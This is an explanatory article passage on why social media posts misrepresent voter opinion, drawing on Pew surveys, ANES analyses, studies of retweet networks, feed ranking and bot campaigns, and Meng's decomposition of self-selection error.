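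People who saw more political content knew more and also took part more. But those who knew more took part less, the opposite of what Waeterloos had expected. *Who Participates in Politics on Social Media, and Why?* (Bernard, 2026) gives her three possible explanations. Informed people may be wary of leaving a permanent record that others can hold them to. Posting may be linked more to feeling knowledgeable than to being knowledgeable. Or many posts may come from people who know one subject deeply, which a general news quiz would miss. Only the first two would make posts a less informed sample of opinion, and the survey was taken at a single time, so it cannot distinguish between the three. Even if people who post do know less, that would not bias an election estimate if informed and uninformed people voted the same way.

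### The reasons people give

Surveys give the most direct evidence on whether silence differs by party. In a 2020 survey, 70% of American social media users said they never or rarely posted about political or social issues. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* (2021) put the share at 74% for Republicans and 66% for Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party. At those rates, on a site with equal numbers of both, Democrats would make up 57% of the people who post about these issues at least sometimes.

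Moderates were quieter in both parties. Among Republicans, 83% of moderates and liberals never or rarely posted, compared with 68% of conservatives. Among Democrats, the figures were 77% for moderates and conservatives and 56% for liberals. Even after correcting the balance between the parties, a researcher could therefore overestimate how far each party is from the centre.

Pew also asked the quiet users why they stay quiet. About a third gave as a major reason that others might use their posts against them, and about a third that they did not want people to attack them for their views. Republicans cited both reasons more often than Democrats (37% to 29% and 36% to 27%), so these fears could bias an estimate of party support. Other reasons were having nothing to add, paying little attention to politics, and not wanting to offend. About a fifth cited each of these, and the parties hardly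 differed, so they mostly reduce the amount of data on party support rather than skew it. They could still bias an estimate of opinion within a party, since moderate and conservative Democrats were more likely than liberal ones to say that they paid little attention or had nothing to add.

Newer figures on why people stay silent cover fewer of them. In March 2024, 65% of X users did not post there at all, according to Pew Research Center's *How X users view, experience the platform*. Pew asked for reasons only from the 11% who posted but never about politics. Of these, 51% said that posting would make no difference, 42% that they wanted to avoid criticism or harassment, and 41% that they did not care about politics.

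People's reasons for not posting about politics vary by site. Among people who posted but avoided politics, McClain and colleagues found that 67% on Facebook said politics did not belong on the site, compared with 36% on X. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported some of the same survey's results for TikTok. Of the reasons it listed, the most common was not caring about politics, at 56%.

Which party's members feel more welcome also depends on the site. Among people who posted about politics on X, 54% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said a major reason was that their views felt welcome. On Facebook, the figures were 12% and 20%. A researcher who measured how much less one party posted on Facebook, and scaled up its posts on X by the same amount, could make the error on X larger.

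## Whether people who post think like people who do not

The error that silence causes in a forecast grows with the number of silent people and with how differently they vote from the people who post. Suppose a share $s$ of the electorate writes nothing about the governor's race. If Hale's support is $y_P$ among those who post and $y_S$ among those who don't, an average that counts each person who posts once misses Hale's true support $y$ by

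$$y_P - y = s\,(y_P - y_S)$$

If 90% of voters post nothing about a race, and a candidate has the support of 55% of those who post and 50% of those who don't, the candidate's true support is 50.5% and an estimate based only on posts is 4.5 points too high. Since most voters post nothing about any given race, the error is nearly as large as the difference between the two groups. Researchers can measure that difference with a survey that records both people's views and how much they post.

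### Party balance among users and among posts

In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2026) used the American National Election Studies (ANES), which interview a probability sample of US citizens before and after each presidential election. The post-election interviews covered 7,449 people in 2020 and 4,964 in 2024. Respondents said how they had voted, which sites they used and, for Facebook and Twitter/X, how often they visited and how often they posted about politics.

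For each of these two sites, Törnberg calculated the Democratic lead over the Republicans in three ways:

$$\text{lead} = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i a_i w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is 1 for a Democratic voter, −1 for a Republican voter and 0 for anyone who chose another candidate, and $w_i$ is the survey weight, which corrects for unequal chances of selection and for nonresponse. The three versions differ only in $a_i$. In the user-weighted version it is 1 for everybody. In the visit-weighted version it is a score for how often the person visits the site, and in the post-weighted version it is a score for how often they post about politics. The posting score is 20 for people who post several times a day, 10, 5 or 2 for those who post less often, and 0 for those who never post.

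In 2020 Democrats outnumbered Republicans on Twitter by all three measures. Weighted by posts, they led by about 56 points, or 78 to 22 if other candidates are ignored. In 2024 the site's users still leaned slightly Democratic, but Republicans led by about 17 points when weighted by posts, or roughly 58 to 42. The balance of posts had swung by about 73 points in four years.

Most of the change came from Democrats posting less. Total political posting on X dropped by nearly half. Democratic voters and people who had not voted posted far less, while Republican voters posted about as much as before. Many Democrats kept their accounts and went on reading, so you would miss most of the change by counting users.

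The size of the swing is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Törnberg (2025) calculated a 45-point Democratic lead in 2020 and a swing of about 50 points from the same surveys and scores. Any such estimate is unstable because few respondents post about politics on X. If a fifth of the 2024 respondents used the site and 14% of those users posted about politics (the rate in McClain and colleagues' survey that year), the calculation would rest on about 140 people, with the most frequent posters counting ten times as much as the least frequent. The scores also rely on self-reports and are the same for someone who posts three times a day and someone who posts 50 times.

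Pew's 2018 data show almost no party difference between heavy and light Twitter users. Wojcik and Hughes matched survey answers to actual accounts and found that 61% of the most active tenth of users were Democrats or leaned that way, compared with 60% of the rest. On three questions about society, the two groups differed by 0 to 7 points. The last column below is a rough estimate of the average weighted by tweets. It gives the most active tenth a weight of 80%, their share of all tweets, and the rest 20%.

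| | US adults | Twitter users | Weighted by tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are or lean Democratic | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| Say Black people are treated less fairly than white people | 54% | 64% | 64% |
| Say immigrants strengthen the country | 57% | 66% | 69% |
| Say women still face barriers to getting ahead | 56% | 62% | 68% |

Twitter users differed from the public by 6 to 10 points, and weighting by tweets added another 0 to 6, so on most of these questions the larger error came from who had an account.

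The near-tie between 61% and 60% is weaker evidence than it looks. The busiest tenth of 2,791 people is about 280, so their figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the comparison could have missed a real gap of several points. It also put people who tweeted a few times a week in the same group as people who never tweeted. Pew Research Center's study of tweets from the following year separated them. Among users who wrote fewer than five tweets in the year, 54% were Democrats or leaned that way, close to the 52% among all adults. The figure was 63% among those who tweeted more but hardly ever about national politics. It was 67% among those who tweeted about national politics at least twice, the people a forecaster would find by searching for political tweets.

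By 2020 the busiest users were also more Democratic. According to Pew Research Center's *Differences in How Democrats and Republicans Behave on Twitter* (2020), 69% of the most active tenth were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 26% were Republicans or leaned Republican. This 43-point lead is in the same direction as Törnberg's 2020 estimate, though Pew counted tweets on every subject. Democrats on Twitter were also more likely to call themselves liberal than Democrats who did not use it (60% against 43%), while Republicans on and off the site were about equally conservative.

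*Politics on Twitter* (Bestvater, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reported that people aged 50 and over wrote 78% of political tweets from US adults. It also reported that older Twitter users leaned less Democratic than younger ones (53% compared with 63% in 2018). Correcting a set of political tweets for age alone would therefore give more weight to younger, more Democratic users. If the tweets already leaned too far towards the Democrats, the correction could make the estimate worse.

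Studies that match survey answers to accounts also have a self-selection problem, because respondents must agree to share their account names. In *Combining Survey and Social Media Data*, about 30% of respondents agreed, and those who opposed COVID-19 measures were less willing to share their Facebook accounts. This was less of a worry for Wojcik and Hughes, because 90% of the confirmed Twitter users they asked took part. Törnberg avoided the problem by using people's own reports of how often they post, which are less accurate than a count of their tweets.

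### Strength of feeling

People who post and people who don't can support the same parties in the same proportions and still differ in how strongly they feel. ANES respondents rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Törnberg measured affective polarization as the absolute difference between the two ratings. Someone who gives Democrats 90 and Republicans 10 scores 80, and someone who gives them 55 and 45 scores 10.

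On both Facebook and X, people with higher polarization scores posted about politics more often. Average posting fell between 2020 and 2024, but the link between posting and polarization grew stronger, especially on X. The most frequent posters on X were Democrats with strong feelings in 2020 and Republicans with strong feelings in 2024. People who felt about equally warm towards both parties posted least in both years.

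Someone who scores 80 has almost certainly decided how to vote, while someone who scores 10 might still switch sides or not vote. If strong partisans on both sides post equally often, a researcher can measure the balance between them correctly and still learn nothing about how undecided people will split.

Tweets from 2018–19 analyzed by Pew Research Center show that people with moderate views can be almost absent from tweets about national politics. The researchers surveyed users on their opinions of President Donald Trump and counted each group's political tweets. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

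| View of Trump | US adults | Twitter users | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 48% | 55% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 29% | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 23% | 30% | 3% |

People without a strong view of Trump were 30% of Twitter's users but wrote 3% of the political tweets. Strong disapprovers wrote 1.3 times their proportional share and strong approvers 1.7 times theirs. Among people with strong views, disapprovers outnumbered approvers by 62 to 38 in the public, 79 to 21 on Twitter, and 74 to 26 when users were weighted by their political tweets. Strong approvers were underrepresented on the site, but they tweeted about politics at a higher rate, which offset part of the gap. These figures describe only who wrote the tweets, because Pew did not classify what the tweets said about Trump.

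Political tweeters also disliked the other side more. Among Republicans who tweeted about national politics, 51% gave Democrats a very cold rating (below 25 degrees), compared with about a third of Republicans on Twitter who didn't tweet about it. The gap was smaller among Democrats.

The same pattern had appeared earlier and outside the United States. In *Understanding the political representativeness of Twitter users* (2014), Barberá and Rivero analysed nearly 70 million tweets that mentioned one of the two main candidates in the 70 days before the Spanish general election of 2011 or the US presidential election of 2012. They then estimated the ideology of each user in random samples of 12,000 Spanish and 50,000 American users who had posted these tweets.

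In both countries these users divided almost equally between left and right. The further a user was from the centre, the more tweets, retweets and replies they wrote. Averaging by user would therefore have shown an even contest between left and right, while averaging by post would have shown a contest mostly between people near the extremes. Most of the users were men, and they were much more likely than the general population to live in cities. Because the samples included only people who had tweeted about a candidate, the study compares heavy posters with light ones and leaves out people who posted nothing about the candidates. Barberá and Rivero also had to estimate ideology because, unlike Pew, they had no survey answers.

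In autumn 2015, Gong, Lim and colleagues surveyed 108 Twitter users and 74 Facebook users, recruited from three Singapore universities, for *On Unravelling Opinions of Issue Specific-Silent Users in Social Media* (2016). The survey covered seven long-running local issues, such as public transport, jobs and population growth. Participants said whether each issue interested them, rated their opinion of it from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive), and said whether they discussed it on the site. Silent users were those who were interested in an issue but never posted about it, even if they posted often about other things. On both sites, more than half of the users interested in each issue were silent on it.

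Silent users were more likely than those who posted to be neutral, and less likely to be positive. This held for all four issues on each site that had at least 20 people in both groups. Silent users were not consistently more or less negative. On public transport, 30.6% of silent Twitter users were positive, compared with 37.5% of those who posted.

Those percentages are 15 people out of 49 and 18 out of 48, so chance could easily account for the gap. The direction was the same in all eight comparisons, which is better evidence, but the comparisons were not independent because the same students answered about several issues. The participants' average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women. The study therefore offers modest support for the idea that people with no strong opinion stay quiet, in a setting very different from American party politics.

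### Differences between topics

Different topics draw different people on the same site. *Quantifying participation biases on social media* (Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi, 2023) defines participation bias more narrowly than this article does, as the difference in demographic make-up, such as party or sex, between the people who discuss a topic and all the users of the site. This difference affects an estimate of opinion when the demographic groups hold different opinions.

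Their method works backwards from opinions to people. In a national poll, 86% of Democratic men, 92% of Democratic women, 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women said it was more important to control gun violence than to protect gun rights. If each group holds the same views on Twitter as in the poll, the share of people tweeting about guns who favour control is

$$\delta = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

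where $x_j$ is support in group $j$ and $w_j$ is that group's share of the people tweeting. The researchers can estimate $\delta$ from tweets and take $x_j$ from polls, which leaves the shares $w_j$ to be worked out.

With men and women in equal numbers, about 89% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans favour gun control. If half of the people tweeting about guns favour it, Democrats must make up 41% of those people, because 41% of 89 plus 59% of 23 is about 50. One question is not enough to find the shares of four groups, so the researchers used eight questions from polls in February and September 2019 and a statistical model that allows for errors in measuring opinions.

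To measure opinion on Twitter, one study analysed about 3 million tweets and removed those from automated and verified accounts. It trained a classifier to judge whether each remaining tweet was for or against, then averaged the results for each user so that prolific users did not count more than others. Twitter's users at the time were 60% Democratic and 35% Republican, with equal numbers of men and women. The model estimated that the people tweeting about guns were 41% Democratic, 59% Republican and 53% male.

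This result depends on the assumption that people who tweet about guns think like the members of their group who don't, and that assumption is in doubt. If Democrats who support gun rights were more inclined to tweet about guns than other Democrats, the model would wrongly count them as Republicans. Either way, people tweeting about guns favoured control less than one would expect from Twitter's party balance.

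Some of that shortfall may arise because the researchers moved each tweet's score towards 50% to allow for the classifier's mistakes. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, 65% support would become 59%, and in the two-party example above the inferred share of Democrats would drop from 64% to 55%.

The researchers tested the model on 21 simulated topics, and it estimated each group's share to within about 3 points on average. But the simulated users held their group's polled opinions whether or not they joined the discussion, so the simulation could not test the assumption that people who post think like those in their group who do not. Other evidence supports the gun result. A separate method that guesses sex from profile information put men at 57% of the users in the data, and in a 2019 Pew poll Republicans were 3.4 times as likely as Democrats to say they visited websites about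 guns at least sometimes. The researchers studied only one real topic, gun control, and called for more work to confirm their findings. According to Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media*, the method works only where survey data already exist.

People's posts about a topic can also differ from their overall opinion of it. Gong and colleagues labelled 5,291 posts about the seven Singapore issues and found 1,421 negative and 462 positive ones. In the survey, Twitter users gave 189 positive and 84 negative ratings on the same issues. The researchers suggest that someone who often complains about crowded trains may still think well of public transport overall. The comparison is loose because some of the posts may have come from the students' contacts. But if the explanation is right, posts would make opinion look too negative even if every user wrote some. A forecaster who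 counts complaints about a governor could similarly underestimate her support among voters who complain but still re-elect her.

### When the difference changes sign

The political side that posts more has changed repeatedly in American data. Barberá and Rivero found that conservatives wrote more than liberals about the 2012 race. In 2018 the busiest tenth of Twitter users were no more Democratic than the rest, in 2020 Democrats dominated political posting, and by 2024 Republicans led. These studies measured politics in different ways, so only the 2020 and 2024 results are directly comparable, because Törnberg used the same questions and scores for both years.

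Posting on X seems to have shifted toward Republicans before membership did. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized reflecting a hyper partisan America* reports two Pew surveys of over 5,000 Americans each. In 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the site, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they used X. By 2025 most of its users were Republicans. A forecaster who looked only at who had an account in 2024 would have seen a nearly balanced site, although Republicans were already writing most of the political posts.

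A correction based on one election can therefore make the next forecast worse. In 2020 the post-weighted Democratic lead was about 56 points, and Joe Biden won the popular vote by 4.5. A forecaster might have concluded that posts on the site overstate the Democratic lead by 51.5 points and planned to subtract that amount next time. In 2024 the posts put Republicans ahead by 17 points, so the correction would have predicted a Republican win by 68.5. Trump won by 1.5, so the uncorrected posts would have been wrong by about 15 points and the corrected ones by 67.

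The partisan balance moved much less on Facebook, with only a modest Republican shift in visits and posts, so the same kind of correction would have caused less error there. The difference in strength of feeling between people who post and people who do not has changed even less. The people furthest from the middle wrote the most in Spain in 2011, in the United States in 2012 and 2018–19, and on both Facebook and X in 2020 and 2024. A forecaster can expect moderate voters to be underrepresented in political posts, but needs a recent survey to know which party's supporters are underrepresented.

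## How the most active users repeat one another

Strong partisans write most of the political posts on social media, and many of those posts are copies of what another partisan wrote, so one opinion appears many times in a dataset. Mustafaraj and colleagues studied tweets about the 2010 Senate race in Massachusetts and found that 60.3% of the tweets from the busiest 1% of accounts were retweets, compared with 29.6% for accounts that tweeted once. In his 2012 review, Gayo-Avello wrote that this vocal minority behaves as a "resonance chamber spreading information aligned with their own opinions".

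### Retweets in Massachusetts

Accounts that tweeted more about the race also retweeted more and used more links and hashtags.

| Tweets per account | Retweets | With a hashtag | With a link | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 14.1% | 29.7% | 42.0% |
| 2–4 | 31.7% | 21.0% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| 5–9 | 36.3% | 29.3% | 42.1% | 22.2% |
| 10–49 | 44.3% | 38.9% | 47.0% | 14.4% |
| 50 or more | 60.3% | 53.0% | 49.4% | 8.0% |

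Mustafaraj and colleagues concluded that the busiest users wanted the largest possible audience. Few people see a reply, so the busiest users' low reply rate fits this explanation. Replies made up 7.6% of their tweets, hardly more than the 6.2% for accounts that tweeted once. Inexperience does not explain the difference between the groups, because the one-tweet accounts were older on average (330 days, compared with 288).

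The 574 most active accounts made 41,769 retweets, about 41% of all the retweets in the collection. Deleting every retweet would lower these accounts' share of the tweets from 29.5% to 20.9%. That is still about 20 times their share of the accounts, so deleting retweets reduces the influence of the vocal minority but doesn't remove it.

The researchers drew a network of the most active accounts, linking two accounts whenever one had retweeted the other. They also classified the accounts as conservative or progressive by their hashtags. The network split into two groups that closely matched this classification, and users mostly retweeted their own side. Some users retweeted the other side, usually adding a comment in response to the original tweet.

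The vocal group wrote 21% of the original tweets in the collection but accounted for only 6% of the retweets by one-tweet accounts. These accounts mostly retweeted famous people and news organisations, such as Barack Obama, John McCain and the *New York Times*. The vocal minority therefore retweeted its own members far more than the wider public did. Counting each user once would still not make these tweets a poll, because retweeting a news headline does not show how someone will vote.

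### From one opinion to 400 records

Suppose Greg belongs to a group of 20 Dorsey supporters who follow one another. One morning he posts that Dorsey will repair the roads, and the other 19 repost it. The data now contain 20 records of one opinion. If each of the other 19 also writes a post that day and the rest of the group reposts it, the group produces 20 × 20 = 400 records.

On the same day, 200 people outside the group each write one post about the race, 120 supporting Hale and 80 supporting Dorsey. Therefore, 120 of the 220 people who posted, or 55%, support Hale.

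A researcher then searches for "Hale" and "Dorsey". A repost contains the words of the original, so the search finds either all 20 copies of a message or none. Suppose every message from the group names a candidate, while a quarter of the other posts, like Ruth's remark about the schools, name nobody. The search returns 400 posts from the group and 150 from everyone else. Of those 150, 90 support Hale, so her share of the posts found is 90 out of 550, or 16%.

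The 400 records are not independent, because they come from 20 people, each heard from 20 times. In a random sample of 400 voters, each person's answer would add new information, and the standard error would be 2.5 points. These 20 people follow one another because they agree, so even the second person's opinion adds little to the first's. The records therefore contain much less information than 400 independent answers would, which statisticians express as a smaller effective sample size.

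Deleting reposts or counting each user once would bring Hale's share back to 53%. But deleting reposts works only if the site labels the copies. If the group pasted the text into new posts, the researcher would find no reposts to delete, and Hale's share would stay at 16%.

Some users in Massachusetts pasted tweets that had been written for them. Mustafaraj and colleagues noticed identical messages from different accounts, then came across the conservative website that supplied its members with 2,758 ready-written tweets. The tweets urged news organisations and journalists to report alleged election fraud, naming 170 of their accounts an average of 24 times each. If 30 members had posted every tweet once, they would have produced 82,740 tweets, more than the whole vocal group wrote in the researchers' collection.

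Brown's supporters repeatedly urged others to join his Facebook page and follow him on Twitter, which increased his fan and follower counts. A social media analyst then treated his lead in those counts as polling data, predicted that he would "trounce" Coakley, and tweeted 11 times to promote the prediction. The researchers found 765 tweets mentioning such "polls". Brown did win, but his fans came from all over the United States, and most Americans could not vote in Massachusetts.

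In *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis*, Deb and Badaway (2019) gathered about 2.6 million tweets around the 2018 US midterm elections, and 72% were retweets. They also compared the number of tweets containing "#ivoted" in each state with the number of votes cast there. Excluding retweets made a significant difference only in Texas, where they suspected that the popularity of Senate candidate Beto O'Rourke had affected the count. But the hashtag measured turnout, and supporters of both parties used it. Retweets would distort an estimate of who is ahead more if one side reposted more than the other.

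### Resonance chambers and echo chambers

In an echo chamber, people's beliefs grow stronger because they keep meeting others who share them. The term covers what people see and how it changes them, while "resonance chamber" refers to what a group of heavy users posts. Someone who reads opposing views all day and reposts only her own side is in a resonance chamber but not an echo chamber. A forecast based on posts can therefore be badly wrong even if echo chambers are rare.

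Researchers disagree about how common echo chambers are. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies and traced much of the disagreement to method. Studies that measure how similar connected users are, or that analyse large amounts of platform data, often find echo chambers. Surveys and other studies of everything a person reads and watches tend not to. Both results can be true, since people may repost only those they agree with and still read more widely.

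Some of the contrary evidence comes from Reddit. De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, identified supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by their posts in the candidates' fan forums. They examined 716,765 replies that these people wrote to one another in 2016 on r/politics, a forum open to both sides. Half of the replies went to a supporter of the other candidate, compared with 45% in a simulation that kept the number of replies each person sent and received but paired people at random.

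These exchanges were not especially friendly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone of Clinton supporters' replies was 0.058 when they answered each other and 0.011 when they answered Trump supporters. The study also covers only r/politics, where the two sides met. About three-quarters of the supporters it identified never wrote there in 2016, and the main Trump forum removed dissenters. The study is good evidence that opponents argue when they share a forum, but it does not measure how much time they spend in forums they don't share.

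Arguments between opposing sides do not make the data more representative either. Clinton supporters were 13% of the users in this network and wrote 35% of the replies. Very active users also replied mostly to one another. Tumasjan and colleagues counted how often posts named each German party. A forecaster who did the same with candidates would add a Clinton supporter's attack on Trump to Trump's total.

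Experiments on whether exposure to like-minded people changes opinions have had mixed results. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a British study in which people discussed immigration policy over video. Those in like-minded groups developed more extreme opinions and more affective polarization, while those in mixed groups became less polarized. On Facebook and Instagram, however, showing people less content from politically similar sources did not make their attitudes less extreme.

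### The majority illusion

A few well-connected people can make an opinion look common to almost everyone else. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* and traced it to the friendship paradox, in which most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average because popular people appear on many people's friend lists.

Suppose 10 people in a community of 100 have 50 connections each, and the other 90 have 5 each. The chance that a randomly chosen connection leads to someone with $k$ connections is

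$$q(k) = \frac{k\,p(k)}{\langle k \rangle}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the share of people with $k$ connections and $\langle k \rangle$ is the average number of connections, 9.5. For the popular ten, $q$ is 50 × 0.1 / 9.5, or 53%. If those ten support Dorsey and everyone else supports Hale, only 10% of the community supports Dorsey, but 53% of connections lead to one of his supporters.

Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% held a particular opinion. In the networks where connections were most unequal, between 60% and 80% of people could find that most of the people they were connected to held it. In a real network of political blogs, an opinion held by 20% could look like the majority view to 60–70%. The illusion was strongest when the best-connected people held the opinion and were linked mainly to people with few connections. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks*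 (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which eight of the 34 members of a karate club share an unpopular belief. Of the other 26, 24 would find that at least half of their friends hold it.

In each of these examples, the researchers decided who held the opinion, so the examples show that the illusion can occur but not how often it does. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) notes that no earlier work had looked specifically at large networks. If the illusion is common, it could affect the data as well as the readers. In the Reddit survey by Zhao and colleagues, people were about half as likely to post a view they thought unpopular. Hale's supporters might therefore stop posting in a community where most people agree with them, because everybody follows the few Dorsey supporters.

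### What ranking by engagement adds

Most large sites now rank posts by expected engagement (likes, replies and reposts) rather than simply by time. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, which included posts from strangers, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), some American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

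The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the chronological feed, while news outlets wrote 11% and 27% respectively. If Greg's group reposts his message quickly, this kind of ranking may show it to strangers, who may also repost it. Ruth's single post, with no reposts, is much less likely to spread.

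Ranking also concentrates attention on fewer accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) compared the chronological and ranked Twitter feeds of a balanced sample of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning people, with both feeds recorded at the same moment in February 2023. Together these people saw about 22,900 accounts in their chronological feeds and 11,800 in their ranked ones. A measure of how far exposure depends on a few accounts was 0.24 for the chronological feeds and 0.46 for the ranked ones. Elon Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one.

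Yet ranking made feeds in this sample less divided by party. A measure of how much people who saw the same accounts tended to share a political side fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Ranking also made feeds more dominated by a few loud voices. Right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences, such as how agitating an account's posts were and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it.

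Which side gains depends on the time and place. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found more content from the far-right AfD in X's default feed than from any other party. It attributed the over-representation of the political extremes partly to engagement and partly to unidentified factors. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranking gave left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. But *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that during the 2022 US midterms, shortly before the platform's major changes under Musk, ranking mattered little compared with whom people followed.

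Engagement is not a reliable sign of support. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that fitted them. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A post attacking Hale could therefore collect hundreds of replies from her supporters, and the ranking system would count each one in the post's favour.

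Ranking can also spread a committed minority's preferences to other users. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this with lists of news articles that participants could click on and highlight. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalization, articles read by people with more extreme views became more popular. Less extreme participants then saw those articles more often and read more of them.

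Seeing different posts changes political opinions only a little. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed for about seven weeks became 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving the other way had no such effect, and neither move changed which party people identified with. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to ordinary feeds or to feeds that favoured constructive posts or added news. Over six months around the 2024 US election, the altered feeds reduced affective polarization by about 1.5 degrees on the feeling thermometer.

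The effect on what people write may matter more to a forecaster, but the evidence for it is weaker. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that users learn from a feed's ranking which messages spread, and gradually write more of them. The paper is a commentary, not an experiment. If Clementson is right, even a complete collection of posts reflects the ranking rules in force when people wrote them. A site that changed those rules between two elections could shift the balance of posts even if no voter changed their mind.

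### When the repeated voices are not voters

Greg's group could vote for Dorsey, but in the extreme case of a coordinated network of fake accounts, many apparent supporters may represent one operator who can't vote in the election.

According to Science News, an anonymous source launched a smear campaign against Coakley on Twitter four days before the Massachusetts election. Nine accounts, all created within minutes of one another, sent 929 replies in 138 minutes to people who had been tweeting about the race. Twitter soon closed the accounts, but other users had already retweeted the messages, which eventually reached tens of thousands of people. Researchers call such an attack a Twitter bomb. In *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010) pointed out that search engines had recently begun to show fresh tweets on the first page of results, which gave fabricated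 political claims an audience beyond Twitter.

The 929 replies would have been only 0.4% of the tweets collected about the race, and counting each user once would have reduced them to nine users among 56,165. The retweets are harder to deal with because real people made them, and the message would remain in the data even if a researcher removed all the fake accounts.

User-weighting fails when an operator runs many accounts that each post a little. If someone adds 100 fake Dorsey supporters to the example above, and each writes one post naming him, Hale's user-weighted share of the search results falls from 53% (90 of 170) to 33% (90 of 270). The fake accounts' activity does not stand out, because each posts no more than Ruth does.

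Prewritten messages were easy to recognise in 2010 because they were identical. A language model can now word the same opinion differently for every account, so a search for duplicate text would miss the copies. Researchers can also use software that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. Deb and Badaway, who did this, warned that errors in identifying bots can lead to false conclusions. A detector that is too lenient leaves fake voters in the sample, while one that is too strict removes real people who post like bots, and the busiest partisans are the most likely to post that way.

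## Why more posts do not cancel the bias

Quadrupling the size of a random sample halves the sampling error, but a larger sample does not by itself reduce the bias from self-selection. Suppose 500 people will vote for Hale and 500 for Dorsey, and 4 of Hale's supporters and 6 of Dorsey's post about the race. Hale has 40% of the people who post, 10 points below her true share. If interest in the race grows and ten times as many people on each side post, Hale has 40 of the 100 people who post, so the error is still 10 points.

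### Where the error comes from

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split this kind of error into three factors. For each voter, let $G$ be 1 if the person supports Hale and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the person is in the data and 0 otherwise. Of the $N$ voters, $n$ are in the data, which is a fraction $f = n/N$. The derivation below has four steps and uses the 100 people who posted as an example.

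1. Hale's share in the data is the number of her supporters who posted divided by the number of people who posted. Dividing both numbers by $N$ turns them into averages over the whole electorate, $\overline{RG}/\overline{R}$, or 0.04/0.1 = 0.4.
2. Subtracting her true share, $\overline{G}$, gives the error, $(\overline{RG} - \overline{R}\,\overline{G})/\overline{R}$. The top of this fraction is the covariance of $R$ and $G$, which measures how far being in the data and supporting Hale go together. Here it is 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.01. Dividing by 0.1 gives −0.1, the 10 missing points.
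3. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, or 0.3, and that of $G$ is 0.5. The correlation is therefore −0.01/(0.3 × 0.5), or −0.067.
4. Dividing $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ by $f$ leaves $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which equals $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$. Here it is 3.

The result is

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

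where $\rho$ is the data defect correlation, the correlation across the whole electorate between being in the data and holding the opinion. The middle factor depends on how much of the electorate the data cover, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 in an even race and smaller in a lopsided one. In the example, −0.067 × 3 × 0.5 = −0.1.

With only 10 people in the data, the correlation was −0.020 and the middle factor 9.95, and their product was the same. When both sides post more in the same proportion, the middle factor falls and the correlation moves further from zero, which offsets the fall. Extra data help if they come disproportionately from the underrepresented side, or if the data start to cover most of the electorate.

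The formula is exact and makes no assumption about how people came to be in the data, but it does require the recorded opinions to be what people actually think. If Ruth praises Dorsey to please her friends, or a researcher takes a sarcastic post literally, the formula does not separate the resulting error from the effect of missing voters.

Random selection works because it keeps the correlation tiny. Its typical size in a simple random sample is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 0.00007 for the 231.6 million people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016. When people select themselves, no one controls the correlation. A researcher cannot calculate it from the posts alone, because everyone in the data has $R = 1$, and needs an outside figure such as the election result.

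### 2.3 million responses worth 400

Meng guessed that the polls of the 2016 US presidential election had together collected about 2.3 million responses, from up to 1% of eligible voters. To find a plausible correlation, Meng used a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. Voting records confirmed that 35,829 of its respondents had voted. After the election, every term in the formula except $\rho$ was known for each state, so Meng could solve for it. The state correlations centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters, but almost all were negative for Donald Trump's, averaging about −0.005.

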